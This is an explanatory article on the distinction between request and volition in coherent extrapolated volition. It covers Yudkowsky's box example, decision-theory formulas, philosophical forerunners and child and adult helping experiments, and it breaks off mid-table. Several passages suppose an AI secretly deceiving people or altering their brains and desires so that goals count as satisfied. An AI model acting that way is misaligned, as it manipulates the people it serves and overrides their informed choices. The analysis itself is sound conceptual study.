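# What people ask for and what they would want: request and volition in coherent extrapolated volition

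## What is the difference between a request and a volition?

A request is what a person says they want done. A volition is what they would want without the mistakes that led to the request. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who writes about the dangers of very powerful AI, introduced the distinction in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay on what goal the builders of such an AI should give it.

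Yudkowsky starts with two boxes, A and B, exactly one of which contains a diamond. You guess that the diamond is in A, so your decision is to take box A, but the diamond is in B. He uses the word "volition" for the sense in which you still want box B. The diamond is your final aim, the thing you want for its own sake. Your desire for box A is instrumental. You want it only because you think it contains the diamond, and you would stop wanting it if you learned it was empty.

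Then he adds a second person. Fred wants a diamond and asks a helper for box A. The helper knows that Fred wants a diamond, knows that it is in box B, and wants to be helpful. Yudkowsky lists six things the helper could do:

- advise Fred to ask for box B instead;
- open both boxes and let Fred look inside;
- hand Fred box B;
- destroy box A with a flamethrower;
- quietly take the diamond out of B and put it into A;
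- let Fred make his own mistake, so that he chooses future boxes with more care.

Which of these is best depends on things the story leaves out, such as how much time there is and how Fred feels about people who overrule him. Yudkowsky does reject the view that there is no problem as long as Fred gets the box he chose. A helper who holds that view may do the same thing as one who wants to teach Fred a lesson, which is to hand over box A, but the second helper has at least thought about what Fred is after. The first is practicing literal compliance, which means carrying out the words of a request without considering their purpose.

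Giving Fred box A seems unhelpful because he asked for it only to get the diamond. Yudkowsky offers four explanations of the sense in which Fred wants box B (his disappointment, his later regret, what he meant by "the box", and what he would have chosen had he known), and in this case all four lead to the same box. The stakes are also low, but they rise with the power of the helper, so Yudkowsky turns next to a genie who grants three wishes. He would keep the genie's bottle locked away unless the genie paid attention to volitions as well as decisions.

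### From Fred to humankind

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the proposal that a superintelligent AI should do what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and should act only where those improved wishes largely agree. Yudkowsky calls working out such wishes extrapolation. He begins with one man and two boxes because this example avoids nearly everything difficult about the proposal. Fred is the only person involved, so nobody has to combine conflicting wishes. He has one aim and one false belief, and he would readily accept the correction. Yudkowsky remarks that the Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from today's Fred that we skip the extrapolation and say "Fred wants box B". People therefore already do, without noticing, a small version of what he wants an AI to do on a vast scale.

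He later restated the proposal in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. In this version, the AI does what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and weigh all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. With these improvements, nearly everyone might want the AI not to turn them into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and take no action on toppings. The article also presents CEV as an answer to the question "What is it to help someone?", asked first about one person and then about a large group, roughly as the original proposal moves from Fred to humankind.

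The definition has stayed fairly stable. *Position* (2026), which defends a rival standard, describes CEV as what humanity would collectively want if it were more rational, knowledgeable and united, and observes that the test of a right answer is still what people would want. Yudkowsky's own confidence in the idea is limited, and he wrote in 2004 that he might scrap it within a year. He didn't, but the Arbital page warns against attempting CEV with the first advanced AI and recommends starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks.

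### The dynamic

In Yudkowsky's account, a person's volition can't be observed directly, so something has to compute it. The AI starts with knowledge about Fred, perhaps a complete readout of his brain or perhaps only an approximate model of his mind, and with other knowledge, including which box holds the diamond. It then does "something complicated" with this knowledge to produce an estimate of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky calls this unspecified procedure the dynamic.

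Calling a process "volition-extrapolating" doesn't guarantee that it finds what a person would want. Yudkowsky notes that he could use the term "volition-extrapolating dynamic" for a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. He thinks Fred would object, and adds that he is "not just saying that" because he imagines the leaves waving westward. A procedure's own output is not evidence that Fred approves of the procedure, because anyone can build a machine, label its output "what Fred really wants" and get the output that Fred approves of the machine.

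Late in the essay, in reply to a reader, Yudkowsky explains what would make one procedure better than the plant. The dynamic should approximate what would happen if someone actually gave the person new knowledge, had them sit and think for a year, or watched their opinions over fifty years of growing up. The estimate can then be judged against something outside itself. In the box case, this is easy to do by opening the boxes and seeing which one Fred reaches for. The plant's leaves would fail that test, or pass it only by luck.

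For harder questions, nobody can run the check. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a friendly AI to look like. Even a crash course would take years, and it might change Fred in many different ways, each leading him to write a different program. Yet some of his present wishes are still relevant. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want an AI that fills the solar system with paperclips.

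Another difficulty is deciding which changes of mind should count. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* distinguishes valid arguments from things that merely change a person's mind, such as a pattern of rotating spirals that hacks the brain. A procedure that showed a simulated Fred the spirals and recorded his new opinions would predict his response accurately but would still be a poor guide to his volition. The dynamic therefore needs both accurate predictions of how Fred would respond and aSuitable choice of which influences to expose him to. Yudkowsky wants that choice, too, to follow from what people would themselves endorse.

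### Three rules for a helper

The box case can be written in the ordinary notation of decision theory, though Yudkowsky does not use symbols for it. Utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the person thinks each outcome is. Let $x$ be the box that Fred receives and $s$ the state of the world, which here means which box holds the diamond. Let $s^*$ be the true state, $p_F(s)$ the probability that Fred gives to each state, $U_F$ Fred's utility and $U_H$ the helper's.

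Fred's request is for the box that maximises Fred's utility under Fred's beliefs:

$$x_{\text{request}} = \arg\max_x \sum_s p_F(s)\,U_F(x,s)$$

His volition, in this simple case, is for the box that maximises Fred's utility under the true facts:

$$x_{\text{volition}} = \arg\max_x U_F(x,s^*)$$

Substitution of aims, where a helper claims to serve Fred and in fact serves other ends, maximises the helper's utility under the true facts:

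$$x_{\text{substitution}} = \arg\max_x U_H(x,s^*)$$

(Strictly, the first formula gives Fred's decision. It gives his request as well so long as he says what he means and doesn't, for instance, mix up the labels.)

Suppose the diamond is worth 100 to Fred and an empty box is worth 0, and Fred is 80% sure that the diamond is in box A. Given his beliefs, box A has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, and box B has 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20, so he rationally asks for A. But the diamond is in B, so A is really worth 0 to him and B is worth 100. The first and second rules use the same values for Fred and differ only in the beliefs.

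The third rule keeps the true facts but replaces Fred's values with the helper's. Suppose that the helper keeps whichever box Fred doesn't get, would also like a diamond, and cares nothing for Fred. Handing over A is then worth 100 to the helper and handing over B is worth 0. So the helper gives Fred box A and can truthfully say that he asked for it. A helper with other tastes might hand over B for reasons that have as little to do with Fred. You can't tell from the box alone which rule a helper is following. In *Positive Alignment*, a paper on AI that supports human flourishing, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) draw much the same moral line between a system that people authorise to bring their immediate actions into line with their own higher-order goals and one that defines those goals for them.

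By his own reckoning, Fred should agree to the second rule before he knows where the diamond is, provided the helper knows. The instruction "give me whichever box has the diamond" guarantees him a utility of 100, while "give me box A" has an expected utility of 80. He can see this while still thinking that A is the better guess. The argument weakens if the helper may be wrong. A helper who picks the right box with probability $q$, wherever the diamond is, gives Fred an expected utility of $100q$, which beats his own guess only when $q$ is above 0.8. A well-meaning helper who is right seven times in ten would do better to give Fred what he asked for. The argument also assumes that the helper is using Fred's utilities, which Fred has to take on trust.

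Among the six responses, advising Fred and opening the boxes both change his beliefs so that his request matches his volition. Moving the diamond changes the world so that his mistaken request gets him what he wants. Handing over B overrides his request without changing his beliefs. If Fred ends up with the diamond, each of these scores 100, because $U_F$ includes only the diamond. A real Fred might mind the secret switch a great deal, and to represent that, the utility function would have to include how he got the diamond as well as whether he got it. *Position* raises a related worry about CEV on a large scale, that an AI following it would deceive people if idealised humanity approved of some benevolent deception. A fuller utility function would take people's dislike of deception into account, but it would not rule deception out.

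### When more than the facts change

The step from the first formula to the second only corrects Fred's factual error about a box, and the same Fred evaluates before and after. Fuller extrapolation also changes the person who evaluates. On Arbital, Yudkowsky names three directions for it: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with, to some degree, more self-control. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might stop if a printout of their emotions showed mostly bitterness towards the people who wear them.

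In symbols, $U_F$ becomes $U_{F'}$, where $F'$ is Fred after the arguments and the self-examination. Suppose the helper could also give Fred a warm coat in place of either box. Today's Fred values the coat at 40 and the diamond at 100. After a year of reflection, he would value the coat at 90 and the diamond at 30. Both Freds know the diamond is in box B, but today's Fred wants the box and the later Fred wants the coat. No further fact about the boxes will settle whose values the helper should use.

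Sometimes even today's Fred gives no clear answer. Yudkowsky describes a Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. He calls this Fred's volition "muddled". The second formula would still return box B, because it doesn't take the refusal into account.

### Orange juice and lemonade

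In a later example on Arbital, Yudkowsky describes a friend who asks you to bring them orange juice from the refrigerator. You find no orange juice, but there is lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you imagine your friend would want it if they knew what was in the refrigerator. You have extrapolated their volition in a small way, by using your model of how they decide to imagine what they would choose with better information.

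This case resembles the one with the boxes but differs in two ways. Fred's helper could have done exactly what Fred asked, whereas here you can't, so you have to choose between bringing lemonade, bringing some other drink and coming back to ask. We also know that Fred wants a diamond, but you don't know why your friend wants orange juice. If they are thirsty, lemonade will probably do, but if they are halfway through a recipe that needs orange juice, it won't.

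In a variant on the same page, the refrigerator does contain orange juice, but the juice is poisonous, and your friend is not trying to poison themselves. Yudkowsky uses this example against the naive notion that help is "giving people whatever they ask you for". You could do exactly what your friend asked, but you need to know very little about them to see that you shouldn't. Offering lemonade when there is no juice requires a guess about whether your friend is thirsty or baking, which hardly matters when the juice is poisonous.

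## In what sense does someone want what they did not ask for?

Fred never asked for box B, and if the helper had pointed to it he would have turned it down. So "Fred wants box B" can't mean quite what "want" usually means. Yudkowsky gives four statements of what is wrong with handing over box A, and each suggests a different meaning:

- **Happiness:** Fred was disappointed on opening box A and would have been happier on opening box B.
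- **Regret:** If Fred chooses A, he will predictably look back and wish he had chosen B. If he chooses B, he will be satisfied.
- **Description:** Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond", and chose A only because he guessed that it was that box.
- **Knowledge:** If Fred had known which box contained the diamond, he would have chosen B.

In the original story, all four lead to box B, so Yudkowsky does not need to choose between them. Small changes to the story make them lead to different choices.

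### Four changes to the story

Suppose the helper gives Fred the empty box A, along with a drug that leaves him more content than the diamond would have. On the happiness reading, A is now the better box. The regret reading rules out neither box, because Fred will be satisfied with either. But he wanted a diamond and doesn't have one. If he had known about both the diamond and the drug, he would still have chosen B, unless he cares only about how he feels.

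The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) that we want real money, success, love and respect, and wouldn't accept the illusion of them even if we couldn't tell the difference. He also retells a story about Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred torment to being unable to think clearly. Harsanyi expects that most patients would take the painkillers, and he thinks their considered judgment should settle the matter for them, as Freud's did for him.

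Suppose Fred gets box B and is delighted with his diamond. A week later, a charismatic stranger convinces him that owning diamonds is shameful, using arguments Fred would reject after a night's sleep. He now wishes he had taken box A, the empty one. A helper who foresaw this and wanted to spare him regret would have given him box A, although Fred made no mistake about the boxes. If the stranger had instead shown him that children had mined the diamond, Fred would regret his choice because of a fact he would have wanted to know. Regret alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Sometimes a helper can't use regret to decide at all. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wouldn't want a banana if they got one tomorrow, but would complain indignantly if they didn't get one.

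The description reading fails when Fred has a reason to want box A itself. Suppose he asks for A because he thinks the diamond is in it, and hasn't noticed that A is his late mother's sewing box, which he lost years ago and would rather have than any diamond. "The box containing the diamond" still picks out B, but Fred would be happier with A, would regret passing it up, and would choose it if he knew what it was. A helper who simply obeyed him would hand over the right box by luck. Fred does have two aims here, to get a diamond and to find the sewing box, and each has its own description, but the descriptions don't tell the helper which box to hand over, so the helper has to work out which one Fred would choose.

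Finally, suppose Fred wants a surprise. Box A holds a detective novel and box B holds twenty dollars, and he asks for B because he guesses the novel is in there. If he knew everything about the contents, including who the murderer is, he would take the money, since the novel would be spoiled. On the knowledge reading, then, he would get the wrong box. One repair, which the philosopher Peter Railton adopted, is to ask what the informed Fred would want the uninformed Fred to have.

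This table shows which box each reading picks, if "knowledge" means knowing everything about the boxes and what is in them:

| Story | Happiness | Regret | Description | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in B | B | B | B | B |
| A drug makes Fred content with A | A | either | B | B |
| A stranger later turns him against diamonds | B | A | B | B |
| A is his mother's sewing box | A | A | B | A |
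| A holds a novel, B holds money | A | A | A | B |

In Yudkowsky's own statement, Fred learns much less, only the answer to "Which box contains the diamond?" In the last story, if Fred learned only the matching fact, that the novel is in A, he would choose A and still enjoy the book. But if he learned only where the diamond was, he would miss the sewing box. So the knowledge reading needs a rule about which facts to supply, and supplying all of them isn't always right.

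### Wanting under a description

Philosophers call a desire *de dicto* (about what is said) if it is for whatever fits a description, such as "the box containing the diamond", and *de re* (about the thing) if it is for a particular object, such as box B. Cohen (2008) illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Someone who says "I want a sloop" may want a particular boat, or may just want, in Quine's phrase, "mere relief from slooplessness".

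Let $D(x)$ mean that box $x$ contains the diamond. The *de dicto* claim about Fred is

$$\text{Fred wants it to be the case that } \exists x\,(D(x) \wedge \text{Fred gets } x)$$

and the *de re* claim is

$$\exists x\,(D(x) \wedge \text{Fred wants to get } x)$$

In the original story, the *de dicto* claim is true. The *de re* claim is that there is a box with the diamond in it and Fred wants that very box. That box is B, which he would turn down, so the claim is false in the ordinary sense. With the sewing box, by contrast, Fred wants that particular object back, whatever is in it.

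Fred wants the box containing the diamond, and that box is box B, but it doesn't follow that he wants box B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* explains that a sentence about an attitude, such as wanting, may not stay true when we swap one name for another name of the same thing. We nevertheless make this swap to get from Fred's desire to his volition, and the helper can make it only by knowing, as Fred doesn't, that the diamond is in box B.

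A desire for a particular thing can be either instrumental or final. Fred wants box A only as a means, but he wants the sewing box for its own sake. Many desires are mixed. In Harsanyi's example, someone prefers one concert to another partly for the music and partly for the chance to meet friends there. Means can also become ends. An engineering student might take up mathematics as a tool and come to love it. A helper who then offered the student a calculator in place of the mathematics course would serve the student's original aim but not the present one.

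Even a correct description of what someone wants can leave a lot out. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) discuss Millie, who says that she wants to drink some milk. The only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she doesn't drink it. They argue that people are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. Millie isn't disposed to drink the spoiled milk, so she has no desire that just any milk would satisfy.

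But Millie did tell the truth. Grant and Phillips-Brown compare her with two people who say they live in Paris. Brigitte lives just outside the city limits, and would have to take it back if pressed. Yannick lives in the Marais, a district of Paris, so what he says is true but not very specific. They think Millie is like Yannick. She wants milk, and she also wants fresh milk.

Fred's "box containing the diamond" works the same way. If someone has welded box B shut, handing it to him fits his description but doesn't give him what he wants, even though nobody is wrong about where the diamond is. So an accurate report of what someone wants, followed literally, can fail them for much the same reason as a mistaken request.

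### Plato, Williams and Harsanyi

The idea that people can do as they choose without doing what they want goes back at least to Plato's *Gorgias*. Polus, a teacher of rhetoric, admires orators and tyrants because they can kill, rob or exile anyone they please. Socrates replies that they "do literally nothing that they want, but only what they think best", a claim Polus calls monstrous and absurd.

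Socrates argues that people who take painful medicine want health, not the medicine, and that merchants who go on dangerous voyages want wealth, not the danger. In general, he says, someone who does one thing for the sake of another wants the second thing. Tyrants kill and exile people because they think they will benefit from it. If it is in fact bad for the tyrants, they have done what seemed best to them but not what they wanted. Polus reluctantly agrees.

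A modern reader may feel that Polus gives in too easily. The weak point is the move from wanting the end you act for to wanting what is really good.

The medicine example supports only the first of these. The tyrant wants "what is good for me" *de dicto*, and Socrates fills in the description with whatever is in fact good, much as the helper fills in "the box containing the diamond" with box B. But the helper can open the box and show Fred the diamond, while Socrates cannot similarly show a tyrant what a good life is. On this account, only your desire for the good stays fixed, and any mistake about what is good for you should be corrected, even if it shapes your whole way of life. That leaves plenty of room for someone to claim to know your good better than you do, a danger that Isaiah Berlin later made famous.

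The English philosopher Bernard Williams changes much less about the person. In *Internal and external reasons*, he asks when someone has a reason to do something, which isn't quite the same question, but his main example is very like Fred's. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams says the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has one and would be acting rationally, relative to his false belief, if he drank it.

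Williams's rule is that a desire gives you no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if you are wrong that the act would help satisfy it. The man wants to drink what is in the bottle only because he mistakes it for gin. His desire for gin doesn't depend on that mistake, but drinking petrol won't satisfy it. Similarly, Fred wants box A only because he wrongly believes it contains the diamond, and taking it won't satisfy his desire for the diamond.

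For Williams, deliberation can correct failures of imagination as well as false beliefs. Someone may stop wanting something after getting a more concrete sense of what it would be like. But deliberation has to start from what the person already cares about, which includes loyalties and projects along with appetites. Williams discusses Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If deliberating from what he cares about would not lead him to join, then he has no reason to join in Williams's main sense, and Williams doubts that the family's claim could be true in any other sense.

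Harsanyi comes closest to Yudkowsky, and Arbital lists him among the nearest forerunners of extrapolated volition. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their true preferences. Manifest preferences may rest on factual mistakes, careless reasoning or strong emotions that hinder rational choice. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to choosing well. His later paper describes Ron, who has pneumonia and prefers medicine B to medicine A because he wrongly thinks it works better, although his informed preference is for A.

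Harsanyi doesn't correct a person's deeper preferences, because he thinks they are the final test of what is good for that person. He applies this even to a drug addict who concludes, after careful thought, that he would be better off keeping the habit. But when Harsanyi adds up people's preferences to decide what would be best for society, he leaves out sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are among someone's true preferences. He excludes them, without calling them errors, because goodwill towards one person can't oblige you to help them hurt another.

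Yudkowsky relies on a person's own wish to be better to exclude malice, where Harsanyi uses a rule. He imagines a Fred who has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, and who rationalises the decision by saying that Steve hurts people. But Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his earlier plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky accepts the risk that CEV could produce cruel results if most people turned out to have no such wish.

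These views lead to different conclusions about a patient who knows that a medicine would cure her, has thought about it calmly, and refuses it because she has no interest in her health. Socrates counts health as a good, so by his argument she is doing what she thinks best but not what she wants. Williams would say that she has no reason to take the medicine, though he adds that we are seldom sure that such a person doesn't want to be well at some level. Harsanyi would accept the refusal as her true preference.

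### Does Fred want box B now?

You could say that Fred doesn't want box B yet and would want it only if he knew more. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this, since he treats "Fred wants box B" as shorthand for a claim about an imagined, better-informed Fred.

But a claim about what would happen can also be a claim about how things are now. A glass is fragile today even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, it may be true of today's Fred that he would choose B if he knew. Arbital also ties volition to the present person, using the example of a pill that would make you think it right to murder children. Taking the pill wouldn't make the murders right, because on this theory what is right depends on extrapolating the mind you actually have, not the one the pill would give you. By the same logic, drugging Fred until he prefers empty boxes wouldn't change what he wanted when he asked for a diamond.

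Williams distinguishes between saying that a person has a reason they don't know about and saying only that they would have one if they knew some fact. He thinks we say the first when the fact bears closely and immediately on what they are doing, and he suspects that it also matters whether their ignorance helps to explain what they do. Fred asks for A only because he doesn't know where the diamond is, so he meets both conditions, and it seems fair to say that he wants B now. Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer, asked about the code of an AI, is the opposite case. He *would* want some design or other, but it would be strange to say that he wants it already.

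Yudkowsky measures this by what he calls distance, roughly how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are today. Fred would readily agree to take B, so that distance is short. The distance to sparing Steve is medium, because Fred would need a good deal of argument and change before that wish made sense to him.

The difference matters most when the person objects. If Fred wants B now, the helper can check by asking what he wants the box for, and his answer counts as evidence even before anyone opens it. If he would want B only after years of change, his present answers are much weaker evidence, and the helper must rely on a prediction. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping their friends should go no further than the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky's reasons are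 that we are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good.

### What each reading would let an AI do

An AI that followed the happiness reading could alter Fred's brain instead of getting him the diamond. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes a very powerful AI whose goal is to maximise human pleasure. It might alter people's brains so that lying still on the ground gave them the greatest pleasure possible. CEV instead counts happiness only so far as people want to be happy, along with whatever else they want.

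The description reading requires a real diamond, which makes it look safer, but Muehlhauser and Helm point out that an AI could also satisfy desires by changing them. They mean desires that are actually fulfilled, not ones that people only believe are fulfilled. It might be easier to make everyone want to lie quietly on the ground than to build a world that suits their current wishes, especially as those wishes conflict. In Fred's case, the AI would make him want an empty box and then give him one. To rule this out, the AI has to go by the description Fred had in mind before it did anything to him. It could then bring him the diamond in any box, but it would still need to know what he left unsaid, such as that he would like to be able to open the box.

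An AI that chose whatever Fred would later approve of could send the persuasive stranger to his door. Yudkowsky instead mostly uses regret as a reason to stop. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to prevent anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

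CEV depends most on the knowledge reading, and Yudkowsky uses the box case to explain "knew more" in his definition. This reading permits an AI to set aside what Fred says based on a prediction of what he would say if he knew more. The more knowledge the AI adds, the further the result can move from anything Fred would recognise. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to require more agreement and more predictability before acting on a distant wish than before heeding a distant warning. Within two days he had doubts about building in such rules from the start, because they might make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

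## What do people do when a request rests on a mistake?

The box story appeals partly because handing Fred box B looks like what any decent helper would do. The case for CEV relies on this everyday idea of helping, and experiments can test whether people help this way. Psychologists have tested infants with two boxes and an adult who is wrong about what is inside, and economists have asked thousands of adults whether they would let a stranger make a mistake.

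### The caterpillar and the sefo

Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009), in *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, tested infants in a situation much like Fred's. A man plays with a stuffed caterpillar, puts it in one of two boxes and leaves to fetch his keys. While he is away, a second experimenter sneaks the caterpillar into the other box and locks both boxes with wooden pins. The man comes back, tugs at the lid of the box where he left the toy, can't open it and looks disappointed. The infant has seen how the pins work and is free to help. In the comparison condition, the man stays and watches the toy change boxes, then tugs at the same box, which he now knows is empty.

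The eighteen-month-olds responded differently depending on what the man knew. When he was mistaken about where his toy caterpillar was, 18 of 25 went to the box that held it. When he had watched the toy being moved, 21 of 25 went to the empty box he was tugging at, apparently because they inferred that a man who knew where his toy was must want something else from that box. Infants who merely helped with whatever he was doing would have opened the box he tugged at in both conditions, and infants who merely liked the caterpillar would have gone to it in both. The result was weaker for sixteen-month-olds. When the man was mistaken, 20 of 25 went to the toy, but when he knew where it was, only 14 of 25 went to the box he was tugging at, which is no better than chance.

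These counts cover only the infants who helped unaided. Another 44 did nothing, and 32 helped only with a parent beside them, though including those 32 barely changes the percentages.

In a pilot with two-and-a-half-year-olds, 10 of 12 took the mistaken man to his toy. Seven children tried to tell him where it was, which is close to the first response on Yudkowsky's list. Another girl told him where the toy was as he came into the room, and when he still tugged at the empty box, she opened it for him. The researchers left her out of the analysis because she seemed to assume that he now knew where the toy was and wanted the empty box for some other reason.

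Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra, in *Seventeen-month-olds appeal to false beliefs to interpret others’ referential communication* (2010), added a spoken request, whereas the man with the caterpillar never asks for a particular box. A woman puts two unfamiliar objects, the spout of a watering can and a lemon squeezer, into separate boxes and leaves. While she is away, a stranger swaps them. The woman returns, points to one box and, in most versions, says that there is a "sefo" in it, a made-up word. She opens both boxes without looking inside and asks the infant to get it for her. Across three versions, 28 of 36 seventeen-month-olds chose the box she had *not* pointed to. When she had watched the swap, 20 of 24 chose the box she had pointed to.

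This resembles Fred's request, but the infants must work out which object the woman means, whereas it is clear what Fred means by "box A". So the sefo result fits the description reading of wanting better than the knowledge reading. Infants may give people the object they meant to ask for, yet still hand over the wrong one when someone clearly means to ask for it.

### Do the infant results hold up?

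The caterpillar result has held up in part. Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues, in *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind* (2018), repeated the experiment with 28 children aged 20 to 32 months, following Buttelmann's advice on the procedure. Of the 14 who saw a mistaken adult, 13 led her to the toy, counting two who first opened the empty box just to show her it was empty. But when the adult knew where the toy was, only 6 of 14 opened the box she was tugging at, and most children seemed unsure what she wanted. The difference between the two conditions was no longer clear.

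In *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2018) got results consistent with the original studies on two helping tasks, but not on tasks that measure where or how long infants look. Another laboratory ran its own version of the caterpillar task twice, with 41 and then 97 eighteen-month-olds, and failed to reproduce the original result either time.

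The sefo result has fared worse. Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Actions do not speak louder than words in an interactive false belief task*, repeated the experiment in two German laboratories with 48 seventeen-month-olds. The infants chose the box the woman pointed to 15 times out of 24 when she was mistaken and 16 out of 24 when she wasn't. Two-year-olds were more literal, and 19 of 20 took the mistaken woman the object from the box she pointed to. They may have been puzzled that she didn't reach for it herself, so Wenzel and colleagues also ran a version in which a table blocked her way, and 18 of 20 did the same. Only adults reliably took her mistake into account.

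We can't safely conclude that small children are literal-minded. Wenzel and colleagues suspect that the task underestimates children, because comparisons with ordinary verbal tests suggest that it measures their understanding of false beliefs poorly. A related experiment has a similar problem. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) showed 160 two-year-olds the films from an earlier study of where toddlers look when someone is about to search in the wrong place. Two of the original researchers took part in the replication. The toddlers gave no sign of anticipating what the person would do, and if they don't anticipate actions at all, their gaze can't reveal what they think the person believes. In *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues (2018) concluded that the evidence doesn't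 settle whether infants do.

### Goals without beliefs

Priewasser and colleagues also suggested that children may bring the caterpillar without thinking about what the adult believes. On this explanation, they have seen her enjoying her toy, expect her to come back for it, and think it would be good if she had it. Philosophers and psychologists call this teleological reasoning, in which people start with what would be good and work out how to bring it about, without considering anyone's beliefs.

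To separate the two explanations, they added a third box that had never held the toy. The adult puts the toy caterpillar in box A and leaves, and someone moves it to B. She comes back and tugs at C. She has no reason to think that her toy is in C, so a child who reasons from her beliefs should conclude that she wants C for something else and should help her open it. Among the children who chose between B and C, 18 led her to the toy in B and 6 helped her with C.

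This shows that bringing the toy is poor evidence that the children considered the woman's beliefs. It doesn't prove that they ignored them, because a child could understand what she believes and still think that she would be happiest with her caterpillar.

This difference matters a great deal to the argument about volition. Yudkowsky's helper sets aside Fred's request because Fred is wrong about the boxes. If Fred knew where the diamond was and asked for A anyway, the helper would have a reason to give him A. A helper who reasons only from goals would bring him the diamond in both cases, so the two helpers behave differently only when the person knows what they are doing. If Priewasser and colleagues are right, the youngest helpers may be closer to the kind who would override even an informed request, with good intentions, than to Yudkowsky's ideal.

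Infants may not even think of helping as making things better for someone. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* reports that infants did not distinguish between a helper who made another character's goal easier to reach and one who made a similar movement that didn't make it easier. The researchers tentatively concluded that infants struggle to understand helping as raising someone else's utility, which is the idea behind the second formula for Fred.

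### A broken cup

By the age of three, children respond to a spoken request much as Yudkowsky would expect. In *When kids know better* (2013), Alia Martin and Kristina Olson had an adult ask for an object that wouldn't work, such as a broken cup to drink water from, when a good one was within the child's reach. Nicholson reports in *Three-Year-Olds Know Better*, for *Scientific American*, that the study included 58 three-year-olds and also used other pairs of objects, such as a real and a toy phone, or a working and a dried-up marker.

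The children usually ignored the request and handed over the object that worked. To test whether they simply disliked giving people broken things, Martin and Olson also had the adult ask for a broken object that suited an unusual purpose. The children then happily handed it over, according to the British Psychological Society's Research Digest (2013). In another of the studies, children warned an adult who was about to use the wrong object, without being asked.

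Of the experiments with children, this one is the closest match to Fred's case. The adult asks for a particular object but wants it only as a means. The child knows what the object is for and that it won't work. The match is still imperfect, because one cup is much like another and the adult loses nothing by getting the good one, since she can put it down and ask again.

Such overriding may have limits in older children. In *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, 100 five-year-olds took part in experiments in which someone asked for chocolate. If chocolate would make that person sick, the children gave fruit snacks instead, but they would not give carrots. They may have thought that a substitute should be something the person would enjoy, or they may have given what they would have liked to get themselves.

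### Adults who can inform or overrule

Studies with adults can examine a more serious kind of interference, which is taking away someone's choice. In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) recruited 8,004 Americans to match the general population on age, sex, education, income and region. Each acted as a "spectator" for an online worker who was due a bonus and could choose between a sure $4 and a gamble that paid $10 or nothing with equal chances. The worker preferred the gamble because of a mistake about the odds, but would prefer the $4 if they knew the right odds. The researchers knew this because they had asked workers to choose under both conditions, and they told the spectators.

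So, like Fred's helper, a spectator knew what the person was about to choose, that the choice rested on a mistake, and what the person would choose without the mistake. The researchers carried out one in five of the spectators' decisions, so they could affect real payments.

Half of the spectators could inform the worker, who would then choose again with the right odds. Between 86% and 88% of these spectators informed the worker, which is like opening both boxes in front of Fred. The other half could only impose the $4 or do nothing, which is like having to choose between handing Fred box B and letting him have box A. Between 30% and 34% imposed the $4. Most let the worker go ahead with the gamble, although they knew the worker would have rejected it with the right information.

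Spectators responded almost identically whether they heard that the mistake was the worker's own miscalculation or that someone had given the worker false information. Republicans and non-Republicans also made very similar decisions.

Bartling and colleagues ran a second study, with 6,033 new spectators, to check whether those who refused to impose the $4 didn't think it was better for the worker. Some spectators had to pick the worker's option themselves and could not leave the choice to the worker, and 69.8% of them picked the $4. Of those who could inform the worker, 82.5% did so, and of those who could overrule the worker, 35.4% did so. Spectators were therefore about half as likely to impose the $4 when that meant overruling the worker as they were to pick it when the choice was already theirs.

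Bartling and colleagues used these three figures to estimate how many people hold each attitude. They assumed that nobody acts in a way they consider worse for both the worker's welfare and freedom.

| Attitude | Would inform? | Would overrule? | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
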